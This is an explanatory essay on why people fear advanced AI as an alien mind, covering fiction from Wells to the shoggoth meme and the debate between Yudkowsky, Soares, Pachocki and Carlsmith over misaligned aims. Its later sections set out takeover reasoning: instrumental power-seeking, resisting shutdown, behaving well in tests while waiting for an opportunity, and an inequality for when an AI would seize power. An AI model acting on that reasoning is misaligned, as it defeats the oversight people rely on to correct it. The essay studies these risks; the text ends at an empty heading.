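# Fear of advanced AI as an alien mind: missing emotion, missing body and unreadable reasoning

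## What people fear in an alien machine mind, and where the idea came from

Many people describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as an alien mind. They picture something that thinks without human feelings, has no living body to limit it, and reaches decisions in ways nobody can fully follow. Some people who build AI also use this language. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, warned in his essay *An Alien Mind* that people could lose control of the future to "an alien intellect exceeding our own". A month later Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for research that underlies today's AI, told the Guardian that people are creating "alien beings" and have only a couple of years to adapt (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

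Pachocki calls machine intelligence alien because the process that produces it is quite unlike the one that produced human intelligence, so nobody can assume it has human principles. In popular use, the word also covers worries about feeling, the body and reasoning, and a person can hold any one of these worries without the others.

### Feeling, body and reasoning

People fear that a mind without emotions would also lack pity and guilt. People hold back from hurting each other partly because another person's pain troubles them. A machine might predict exactly how much someone would suffer and give the prediction no weight. It could harm people out of indifference, without hating anyone. This is why affection comes up in discussions of alignment, the work of getting an AI system to aim at what people intend and value. Pachocki writes that an aligned AI should act with "love for humanity".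 Hinton, in NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, called for spending a lot of money to find out whether people can make AIs "that will always like us more than they like themselves". Hinton himself does not think that machines are unfeeling, though. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, that he believes current models are already conscious.

Embodiment means having a body that one has to keep alive and that limits what one can do. A human body needs sleep, can be in only one place and eventually dies. An AI system is a file of numbers that a computer runs. If the computer breaks, another can run the same file, and a thousand computers can run a thousand copies at once. MIT Sloan quotes Hinton calling such systems "immortal" for this reason. People fear that nobody could contain or stop them. In *Import AI 443* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, Jack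 Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, considered what happens once anyone can download models good enough to run capable agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Companies could then no longer control those agents through their own platforms, and the agents would spread as far as the supply of computing power allowed.

An advanced AI would not need a body to do damage. Pachocki expects AI agents to become able to break into all but the most secure infrastructure, which would let them affect much of the world. Hinton says a machine that is good at manipulation can get people to act for it. Such systems would still need electricity, cooling and buildings, and Hinton imagines that a machine that had taken over might keep people around for a while to run the power stations.

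People fear unreadable reasoning because if they cannot follow how a system reaches its decisions, they cannot predict what it will do in a new situation and may be unable to tell honest help from help that only looks honest. Such a system is usually called opaque, and engineers call it a black box, because people can see its outputs but not how it produces them. Clark extends the worry from one machine to many. Writing about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, he predicted that people will walk into new places on the internet and find "a hundred thousand aliens" talking in languages people do not understand and trading in currencies that suit machines.

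Psychologists have terms for part of this picture. In a survey published in Science in 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the mental capacities of characters including a baby, a dog, a robot and God. The answers fell along two dimensions. Experience is the capacity to feel, which includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and agency is the capacity to plan and act, which includes memory, thought and self-control. Respondents rated the baby high in experience and low in agency, and God the reverse. They gave the robot some agency and almost no experience.

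On that map, the alien mind of popular fear has enormous agency and no experience. A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking, would have even more agency and might or might not have experience. Opacity is not on the map because it concerns what an observer can find out about a mind. The map also shows only what people attribute to a mind, and they can be wrong.

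### What causes the fear and what would justify it

It is easy to mistake an explanation of the fear for a judgment about whether it is justified. Psychologists can study what causes the fear by changing what they tell people about a machine and seeing whether their unease rises or falls. Judging whether the fear is justified requires evidence about the machines themselves, namely whether a system that lacks feelings, or whose reasoning nobody can read, is more likely to do harm.

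Jacob Coxon, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said in remarks reported by NDTV that thinking of superintelligence as an alien mind "we don't fully understand" is "pretty terrifying even without any concrete scenario". The fear he describes seems to come mainly from the lack of understanding itself. As an argument it is incomplete, because people fail to understand many things that never hurt them. It would also need to explain why failing to understand superintelligence makes harm likely.

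Hinton gave the Guardian a reason of that sort. He estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades, and he said that nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. His argument depends on the estimate, not on anyone's feelings. Constantin reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the figure "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific. He also told NDTV that people like Huang have a large financial interest in AI not slowing down, because they want to sell more chips. That interest may well explain Huang's view, but it does not show that he is wrong, just as Coxon's dread does not show that the danger is real.

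People can also fear AI too little. In the abstract of his talk *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton asks why the public is not more scared of an AI takeover. He sets out to rebut several ideas, including the idea that AIs cannot have experiences, emotions or genuine desires. If he is right about the public, believing that machines feel nothing helps to keep people calm, whereas the worry about missing emotion predicts that this belief would frighten them. We would need evidence about what people actually fear to decide between these two accounts.

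### How engineers make a language model

Most current talk of alien minds is about language models. Engineers train these AI systems on very large amounts of text to continue text, then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. This training is why the systems are opaque and why Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed".

In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules, so someone who wants to know why a tax calculator gave a certain figure can find the line that produced it. A language model starts out as a collection of numbers, called weights, set at random. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Engineers feed the model a passage of text and have it assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The model's penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. The penalty is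 about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. An automatic procedure works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the penalty, and adjusts it in that direction. The computers repeat this process over hundreds of billions of words or more.

The model learns something about grammar, chemistry and how embarrassed people behave without being taught these things explicitly, because weights that capture them predict text better and training tends to favour those weights. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to be useful. Engineers next train it on a smaller set of examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, a second model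 learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. More recent models also practise on tasks with results that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems, and learn to write out their reasoning before the answer, which is called a chain of thought.

At each of these stages, the engineers specify what counts as success, and the training procedure searches for weights that achieve it. They choose the data, the layout of the network and the rewards, so a "grown" model is still partly designed, but they don't choose how the finished model gets its answers. They can inspect every weight and follow every multiplication, but the weights have no labels, and each answer depends on a vast number of them acting together. A company could remove all secrecy by publishing the entire file, and readers would still learn little about why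 the model recommended one drug over another.

Pachocki compares studying these systems to neuroscience. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, but they can't describe how it works as a whole in a way that people can fully understand. He calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and says the results sometimes surprise the people who run them and get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

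### From Wells's Martians to Weizenbaum's computers

Writers had imagined most features of the alien mind long before anyone could train one. H. G. Wells gave an early and very complete version in The War of the Worlds (1898), where he describes the invading Martians on the first page as "intellects vast and cool and unsympathetic". His narrator later attributes their lack of feeling to the loss of their bodies. The Martians do not sleep or digest food, and have become little more than brains that put on different machines as people put on clothes. The narrator supposes that they descend from beings not unlike humans, whose brains and hands grew at the expense of the rest of the body, and concludes that a brain without a body would become "a mere selfish intelligence, without any of the emotional substratum of the human being".

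The War of the Worlds gives less support than its reputation suggests to the idea that coldness makes the Martians dangerous. Wells calls their minds cool and unsympathetic, but in the same sentence he has them watching the earth with envy. Before the invasion starts, the narrator asks readers not to judge them too harshly, and reminds them that European settlers exterminated the Tasmanians within fifty years. Those settlers had ordinary human emotions. The Martians' bodies, though minimal, are still vulnerable to earthly bacteria, which eventually kill them.

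The best-known early robots rebel after some of them gain feelings, which challenges the idea that machines are dangerous because they lack feeling. They appear in Karel Čapek's play R.U.R. (1920), the source of the word robot. A factory makes artificial workers from a synthetic living substance, and the engineer who perfected them has left out whatever did not help them work, including feelings. These robots obey. Helena, the wife of the factory's director, then persuades its head of physiology to make some of them more like people, hoping they will understand humans and hate them less. Radius, one of the altered robots, refuses to take orders and wants to be a master himself. The revolt that follows leaves one human alive. Čapek also gives the disaster other causes, including governments that had armed robots as soldiers.

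H. P. Lovecraft's short novel At the Mountains of Madness, written in 1931 and published in a magazine in 1936, supplied the monster that AI researchers later adopted. Explorers in Antarctica find the ruined city of the Old Ones, beings from another world who manufactured shoggoths to do their heavy labour. A shoggoth is a mass of jelly that forms temporary limbs and eyes as the job requires, and its makers control it by hypnotic suggestion. The shoggoths gradually acquire what Lovecraft calls "a dangerous degree of accidental intelligence", with a will that echoes their makers' will but does not always obey it. They rebel, and they still imitate their makers' voices long after the city has fallen. The explorers come to pity the Old Ones, and the narrator eventually calls them men. Lovecraft reserves the horror for the shoggoths, manufactured servants that can imitate anyone and whose aims,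 if they have any, nobody knows.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), brought the idea from fiction into engineering. In The Human Use of Human Beings (1950), he wrote that a machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions literally, so people should examine its rules before letting it decide anything. A machine that can learn, which he compared to the genie in the bottle, need not decide as people would have decided or in a way they would accept. Ten years later, in an article on the consequences of automation, he added that machines may act so fast that people's criticism arrives long after it could have helped, even if they keep the right to criticise. His argument requires only that machines learn and act quickly, as current systems do, and does not depend on whether they have feelings.

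The best-known alien machine mind is probably HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film 2001: A Space Odyssey (1968). HAL runs a spacecraft, speaks in a level, courteous voice, and kills four of the five people on board. Viewers see little more of it than a red camera lens, and the film never spells out its motive. Arthur C. Clarke's accompanying novel attributes the breakdown to a conflict between HAL's orders to hide the purpose of the mission and its basic function of giving accurate information. HAL is a much better example of unreadable reasoning than of missing emotion, though people tend to remember it as cold. When an interviewer in the film asks whether HAL has real emotions, one of the astronauts replies that nobody can truthfully say, and when the same astronaut later disconnects HAL, it tells him that it is afraid.

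In the 1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was dismayed by how readily people confided in it. In Computer Power and Human Reason (1976) he argued that human beings learn what matters to them by having bodies and by growing up among others who treat them as human. Because a computer does neither, he thought its intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, however intelligent it became. He concluded that people ought not to hand some decisions to computers, even when computers perform well, though he did not predict a revolt. He also complained of opacity, giving a chapter to programs that people had written line by line but that had grown so large, after years of patching by many people, that no one understood them any longer.

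### The shoggoth with the smiley face

*Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, by Goujon and Ricci, uses 1,271 posts and 630 images from the social network X to trace the stages by which people came to associate Lovecraft's monster, the shoggoth, with AI. The first comparison came after an image from a Google research project leaked onto the forum Reddit in June 2015. A neural network had turned a photograph into a lump of merging animals with too many eyes, and one commenter asked whether it had created a shoggoth. For the next seven years, people who linked shoggoths to AI mostly meant that AI images looked like them.

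On 31 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the comparison shifted from the pictures to the model itself. In an exchange on X about the new chatbot, one post held that humans could not accept the truth about GPT-3 and so had modified it to make it understandable. A user called Tetraspace answered with a crude black-and-white drawing made in Microsoft Paint. It shows two nearly identical creatures covered in tentacles and eyes. Over one stands "GPT-3". Over the other stands "GPT-3 + RLHF", and this creature has a small smiling mask. The monster stands for the model after pre-training, when it has absorbed an enormous mass of human writing and can continue any of it. The mask stands for the training that makes it polite and helpful. (ChatGPT's base model was in fact GPT-3.5.)

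Other users soon improved the drawing. A version from February 2023 was close to a teaching diagram. Its arrows linked the monster's largest mouth to pre-training, a pink human face to the examples of good answers, and a yellow smiley to the final training on human preferences. A month later Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used this picture to explain those stages in a series of posts that drew nearly 700,000 views. Goujon and Ricci distinguish such teaching from a more social use, in which AI workers and enthusiasts shared the shoggoth on stickers, mugs and soft toys to show that they belonged to a group that got the joke and was concerned about alignment.

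The joke shaped how insiders talked about odd behaviour. When a pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, that it wanted to be free and alive, a friend of his in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth". *Behold the AI shoggoth*, by Farrell and Shalizi, reports the remark and treats the monster as a relative of markets and bureaucracies. The friend's phrase implies that the strange reply came from the real creature and the ordinary replies from its mask. But training on human preferences adjusts the same weights that pre-training produced, so the mask is not a separate layer that can be removed. A model trained on a lot of fiction about machines longing for freedom can also write such lines without any hidden self behind them.

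The exchange that led to the drawing also contained a different idea, which most later versions dropped. The post claimed that GPT-3 is a mirror. On that reading, the thing behind the smiling mask is frightening because it contains so much of what people have written, and people asked for the mask because they did not want to see it.

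## The case that a mind built differently would have different aims

The shoggoth drawing shows a monster behind a mask but gives no reason to think the monster is dangerous. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI companies are growing minds with aims that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence made this way would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building a superintelligence any time soon "would be a death sentence".

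Much of the reasoning is older than the book and goes back to Yudkowsky's earlier essays and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It has five premises:

1. Possible minds vary far more widely than human minds do.
2. Intelligence does not fix goals, so a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal.
3. Training selects behaviour and leaves open the motive behind it, so a trained system may have aims that its makers neither chose nor know about.
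4. A capable system with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and to prevent people from stopping it.
5. Nothing in the system's other motives or in its surroundings would reliably keep it from acting on that reason.

If all five premises are true, a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably take control of the world away from people. Supporters often leave the fifth premise unstated, but without it the other four show only that such a system would have a motive to do so. None of the five is about emotion, so the argument would apply equally to a machine with strong emotions.

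### The range of possible minds

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) asks readers to imagine a space of all possible minds, and argues that all human minds would form one small, tight cluster in it. His examples are Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the slapstick comedian. Their personalities seem very different because people are used to judging differences between humans, but an observer who saw their brains side by side might be unable to tell which was whose.

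An alien from another planet would probably have aims closer to ours than an AI would. The alien would have evolved, so it might well seek food, avoid injury or protect its young. If it came from a social species, it might also be loyal to its group and resent freeloaders. An AI need not care about any of these things. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to keep calculating digits of pi.

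Bostrom thinks people overlook this because of projection: they assume other minds work like their own. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a giant insect-like monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and apparently assumed the monster would too.

We can't infer where a particular AI will fall in the space of possible minds from the size of that space, because nobody makes an AI by picking a mind at random. Bostrom was writing before large language models, and he expected an AI with a simple goal to be easier to build than one with human-like values. Companies have since built AI by training it on vast amounts of human writing, which could put it much closer to human minds than he had reason to expect. Given his premise, though, we still can't assume that a system will resemble people just because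 it is intelligent and people made it.

### Why intelligence would not supply good aims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Orthogonal means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one does not determine its position on the other. If the thesis is right, a superintelligence whose final goal was to count sand would not necessarily give it up as pointless. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to become unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long.

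One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become good if moral truths exist and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them. Bostrom does not deny that such truths exist, but he replies that a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to understand them fully. To show that someone can plan well without good sense, he uses a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his own pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still plan skillfully to carry out such choices.

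Yudkowsky and Soares give a more mechanical argument in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their book. They imagine a person who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person would work out how to make cubes efficiently and would keep making them even after realising that cubes are boring. A machine with no family to feed could perform the same calculations if its design made it take whichever action led to the most cubes. It could also get top marks in an ethics exam by working out which action people would call good, without the answer influencing what it did.

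Yudkowsky has also defended a stronger version. It concerns a function U that scores every possible outcome. According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an agent can steer towards high scores without any harder thinking than it takes to work out which policies would lead to them. If people who were paid enough could work out how to fill a warehouse with cubes, then a mind that wants the cubes for their own sake is also possible, and it need not be twisted or inefficient.

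These arguments concern only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people establish this possibility and then argue as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation are hardly related in practice. The main defenders of the orthogonality thesis concede that the second claim does not follow from the first. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not establish how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that any method of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instil than others. The thesis is as compatible with a kind superintelligence as with a murderous one, so anyone who expects a murderous one needs evidence about how training shapes an AI's goals.

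### What training selects

Training adjusts a model's weights according to how well its outputs score. Two versions of a model could give the same honest answers, one because it aims at honesty and the other because it aims at approval. If they behave identically in every training situation, they get the same score, so engineers cannot tell from the score which version they have.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that something like this has already happened to human beings. Natural selection kept the genes of whoever left the most descendants, but few people want descendants above all else. They want sex, sweet food and the company of their children, which used to go together with reproductive success. Then people invented contraception, and most were happy to have sex without having children. A speaker in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this argument, says that the concept of fitness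 appears nowhere in human motivations. Our ancestors behaved as natural selection favoured until technology gave them more options, and the difference between what it had selected for and what they wanted then became obvious. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to surprise us in a similar way.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* argues that AI training differs from evolution in ways that make human-like motives less likely to arise. A human genome has about three billion bases, or some 750 megabytes, far too little to hold a complete guide to when lying is useful. Early humans also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Genes that made people care about honesty and about their friends were a compact solution to both problems. AI training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers directly and can store a vast number of separate conversational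 patterns, so the compact solution is much less necessary. A model can learn to predict what a loyal friend would say without becoming loyal, just as it can predict what a drunk person would say without getting drunk.

Critics have attacked the analogy with evolution on several grounds. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares training a model for a particular task with the work of an animal breeder, who knows which traits she wants and can reject animals that lack them. (Gradient descent is the automatic procedure that adjusts the model's weights.) In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay written in 2025 shortly before he joined Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that natural selection could not have made our ancestors aim at reproductive fitness, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn early in training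 what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, so later training can use those concepts. Carlsmith adds that anyone testing early humans could easily have discovered that they did not care about fitness for its own sake, and that AI companies can run such tests on their models, although evolution ran none.

Pessimists can answer the point about concepts with the example of the titanium cubes, since a system can understand honesty perfectly well and be unmoved by it. Carlsmith accepts this and claims only that a concept is more likely to shape a system's motives if the system already has it. That seems right, and it weakens the analogy without removing its main lesson. Human history provides one clear case of a process that rewarded one thing and produced minds that wanted others, but one case cannot show how often this will happen or how far a trained AI's aims would stray from what its training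 rewarded.

### Why almost any aim would favour gaining power

Suppose that training does produce a system with an odd but apparently harmless final goal, such as calculating digits of pi. The system could calculate more digits if it had more computers and electricity. It could calculate none if somebody switched it off, and few if somebody gave it a different goal. A machine that counted sand would have the same reasons to acquire resources, keep running and protect its goal from change. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will converge on many of the same instrumental goals, which are goals pursued for the sake of something else. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.

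A machine can have a reason to preserve itself without fearing death. Other researchers speak of AI "drives", but Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests that the machine feels urges as people do. He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though nearly everyone with plans for the future has a reason to do it.

Modest goals do not necessarily solve the problem. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could finish the job and then use more resources to check that there were 32. Each check would make it slightly more certain, and if checking used up nothing it cared about, it would have no reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares extend the point to the messy motives they expect from training. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes from their book, they write that a large mixture of preferences will probably include at least one that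 is open-ended. Such a system could always get a little more of what it wanted by using a little more matter and energy.

Bostrom qualifies the thesis in ways that popular versions tend to leave out. Resources are worth having only if the system can obtain and use them with little effort, and competitors may already have taken them. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any single copy if something with the same goal survives. A system might also serve people well for a long time because doing so best served its goal. It would act against them as soon as it expected that getting rid of them would serve that goal better, so its earlier good conduct would be poor evidence of its goal.

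*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the book's supplement, addresses the hope that an AI that cared about people even slightly would spare them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there are a great many ways to care a little about humanity and that people would be happy with very few of them. They suppose that an AI spends a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, which outnumber every other animal. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

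They also describe an AI that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and so makes people repeat the same perfect day for ever. The example illustrates the fragility of value, the idea that if a powerful enough system pursues a slightly wrong picture of the good future as hard as it can, the result may be worth almost nothing to people.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

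Advanced AI could be unpredictable without behaving erratically. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) illustrates this kind of unpredictability with an amateur watching the chess champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. She cannot predict Kasparov's moves, because if she could, she would play as well as he does. She can only guess the strongest move she can see, and she would make the same guess for either man. Her predictions of single moves therefore give her no reason to think one of them is better. She would still bet on Kasparov, because believing he is the better player means expecting him to win.

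*Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, includes the objection that coins have the same property. Nobody can predict any one toss, yet the chance of getting between 40 and 60 heads in 100 tosses is about 96%, and a coin is not intelligent. But heads and tails balance out because nothing steers the tosses, whereas Kasparov wins because he chooses each move for where it leads. If somebody replaced his moves with random legal ones, he would lose. An observer can trust him to find a good move even in a position that neither of them has seen before.

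Applied to AI, the example describes a fear of a predictable outcome reached by unpredictable steps. Bostrom similarly writes that we could predict that a superintelligence would pursue resources and security, but not the specific actions it would take. It might even exploit physical effects that nobody has discovered. The example also supplies part of what was missing from Jacob Coxon's remark about terror without a concrete scenario, because someone can have excellent reasons to expect Kasparov to win without being able to explain how he will do it.

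However, the chess forecast also depends on the amateur knowing that Kasparov wants to win and on both players starting with equal forces. Nobody knows what a future AI will aim at, so the AI forecast has to rely on instrumental convergence to identify an aim that most such systems would share. Equal forces matter because a good club player would probably beat Kasparov if he started without his queen and both rooks. The strength of an AI's starting position will depend partly on what people let it access, including money, computers and other machines.

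### Pachocki's argument from generalisation

Pachocki reaches a similar worry while assuming much less, since he makes no claim about what almost any intelligent agent would want. He calls machine intelligence alien because of the unfamiliar process behind it. For the same reason, he thinks a machine that had learned human principles might not generalise from them as a person would when it met situations unlike those it was trained on. A child taught not to take sweets from a shop will usually see that the rule also covers a neighbour's bicycle, because the child shares so much with its teachers that a few examples are enough. Nobody knows how much of such a lesson a machine would apply to new situations.

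Pachocki distinguishes two things people might want from an AI, goal alignment and value alignment. A system has goal alignment if it tries to achieve the goal someone has given it, which includes following instructions in the right order of priority and trying to understand what the people it works with want. Value alignment, which is more fundamental, is the ability to hold high-level principles and extend them sensibly when instructions conflict, the situation is unfamiliar or someone is trying to lead the system astray.

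Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to shorten its waiting list. An agent with goal alignment would work hard at this, and might remove everyone who had missed a phone call. An agent with value alignment would see that the hospital wants to treat its patients, and would keep those people on the list without being told to. Pachocki admits the boundary is blurry, since anyone who takes a goal seriously has to ask what the person who set it intended. He considers value alignment the more important problem in the long run. It has to cover cases nobody foresaw and hold whether or not the system believes people are watching.

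Pachocki describes two ways in which companies currently try to produce it. They can reward a model for following a written set of principles while it learns to carry out tasks, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average, but it depends on training covering enough kinds of situation. They can also build on what the model absorbed from human writing, for instance by adding texts that encourage good behaviour. This can fail when further training pushes the model towards very hard objectives, because the model can learn to twist good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the objective. He sees signs of both weaknesses in security incidents earlier in 2026.

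He writes that no one has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, and he doubts that people will find one soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore have to rely on testing and on observing models' behaviour, including their chains of thought. He concludes that nobody has yet earned the confidence needed to keep making AI more capable at full speed. This is a weaker conclusion than that of Yudkowsky and Soares, since he does not claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone by default, and he still hopes for an aligned one. To answer him, a critic has to give positive reasons for trust, not just find fault with stories about paperclips.

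### Carlsmith's reply: safety does not require a human-like mind

Carlsmith thinks it plausible that trained AI systems have strange motives, but he denies that this alone would lead to catastrophe. He calls a motive human-like if it is built from human concepts, whether or not any human has it, so a machine that wanted to maximise paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would have a human-like motive. A strange motive, in his sense, leads to the expected behaviour in training and to odd behaviour elsewhere, so saying that an AI has strange motives only means that it will behave oddly on some inputs. To cause a catastrophe, the AI would have to behave badly on the particular inputs that give it a chance to do great harm, and it would have to do so by seizing power.

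He compares such systems to programs that sort photographs. Changes to a picture that would never fool a person can make the program misread it completely, so the program evidently does not recognise things as people do. It still identifies cats well enough for practical use, even in photographs quite unlike those it was trained on.

Carlsmith also imagines an AI that refuses to seize power partly because it cares about honesty. A second AI cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is harder to predict, but it is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in cases that matter, such as whether to seize power, and they may not. Two honest people may disagree about far-fetched cases, and we do not conclude that one of them will cheat us in the next unusual situation.

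Carlsmith largely accepts the fragility of value for what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, an AI that people would trust to shape the whole future without correction. But he thinks no one should be building a sovereign. He wants AI that follows instructions safely and rejects any option to go rogue, for example by escaping human control or resisting shutdown. Researchers call an AI that accepts correction in this way corrigible. A sovereign pursues an outcome as hard as it can, which drives it towards extreme cases where a small error in its values becomes a large one. A rule against going rogue can work more like a filter on actions, which requires less precision, just as deciding whether a photograph shows a cat requires a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible.

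Carlsmith also separates the things that would affect an AI's decision to go rogue: how much it wants the power, how satisfied it is with its other options, how averse it is to the act itself and how much it fears failing. A rough inequality shows how they fit together. Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds, G what the AI would gain over its best harmless option, L what it would lose by failing, and I its aversion to the act. It makes the attempt if

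p × G > (1 − p) × L + I

If success is practically certain, p is close to 1 and the possible loss hardly matters. If the AI also has so many routes to power that it can find one it doesn't object to, then I drops to zero and any gain is enough. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally picture an AI in this position. He expects earlier systems to face a real chance of failure, and he wants developers to lower p by restricting what a system can reach and to raise I through training.

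He is somewhat encouraged that current models follow instructions fairly well in situations their training did not cover. He argues that people who treated the Bing chatbot's outburst as evidence that alignment is hard should also take into account how rarely such things happen. In the cases he knew of where models deceived people or resisted shutdown, they were mostly pursuing recognisable ends, such as finishing a task. He had not seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a truly strange long-term goal.

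Carlsmith lists serious difficulties with his own proposal, each of which is harder to judge when an AI's motives are strange. If a rule blocks one route to power, an AI working hard towards a long-term result may find the nearest route that the rule does not cover. An aversion that is too weak will give way when the AI has a lot to gain, and one that is too strong may make the AI too cautious to be useful. Worst of all, an AI might behave well in tests only because it was waiting for a better opportunity, and its record would then mislead the people studying it.

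### Where the two sides part

Yudkowsky and Soares are not reassured by good behaviour in current systems. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they write that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. Elsewhere in the supplement, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, they add that today's AIs may only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, whereas a superintelligence would meet them constantly because greater intelligence brings more options. On this view, Carlsmith's photo-sorting program is a poor guide to superintelligence because the program never becomes intelligent enough to change what there is to photograph.

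They also doubt that an AI could remain corrigible as it became more capable. A corrigible AI lets people change its goals, even when the change defeats what it is currently trying to do. They compare accepting such changes to an injury to the AI's ability to steer, and they expect corrigibility to be difficult to maintain. Yudkowsky has supported the point with coherence arguments. If an agent's preferences are inconsistent, a clever trader can lead it through a series of exchanges that it welcomes individually but that together leave it poorer. He reasons that powerful agents will avoid such losses by pursuing one consistent goal, which leaves little room for rules about which actions to refuse.

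Carlsmith answers that an agent can refuse certain actions at every moment without having inconsistent preferences at any single moment. Even where inconsistency does harm an agent, the harm may be small. A person who wants to succeed in life will usually gain more from exercise or a public speaking class than from making himself immune to bets that exploit his inconsistencies. Bostrom, whose work the pessimists build on, conceded something similar in 2012, noting that an agent that does not expect to meet a savvy bookmaker loses little by leaving some of its beliefs incoherent.

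Both sides accept that possible minds vary widely, that intelligence does not guarantee good aims, and that an AI with long-term goals would have some reason to seek power. Carlsmith also grants that training may well leave AI with strange motives. The two sides disagree about the fifth premise, that nothing would reliably keep such an AI from acting on its reason to seek power, and specifically about whether restraint it learned while it could do little harm would last once it could do a lot.

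Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI makes that transition as it becomes far more intelligent, so its earlier behavior is weak evidence of how it will behave afterward. Carlsmith thinks developers could separate the two changes by raising an AI's abilities while it has no dangerous options, testing it thoroughly at that level, and only then giving it wider access. His plan depends on how companies behave as well as on how minds work, since a company racing its rivals might skip the testing. The plan would also be harder to follow if Pachocki is right that AI will increasingly drive its own development, because developers would have less time at each level of ability.

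Yudkowsky and Soares need a strong version of the fifth premise to justify their book's title, and they have not established it. Carlsmith points out that there are arguments that a slightly wrong picture of the ideal future leads to disaster, but he knows of no comparable argument about a slightly wrong aversion to seizing power. His own case shows only that an AI with strange motives could be safe, which he does not find very comforting. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AI turning down chances to take control when it is smarter than people and has strange drives. He wants researchers to use earlier, weaker systems to help find another way to build a superintelligence.

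## What follows if a machine has no feelings and no living body

Carlsmith's inequality includes two things that usually restrain people: an aversion to the act itself and a fear of what they would lose by failing. In people, both seem to depend heavily on having a body that feels. Researchers who agree that AI has no such body still draw opposite conclusions. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his collaborators think the lack of one makes AI dangerous, because nothing in it would hold it back. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks that a system with nothing at stake cannot care about anything, including taking over the world. Hinton agrees that machines lack a mortal body, which he thinks gives them an advantage over us, but he thinks they can feel.

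### What feeling does for human decisions

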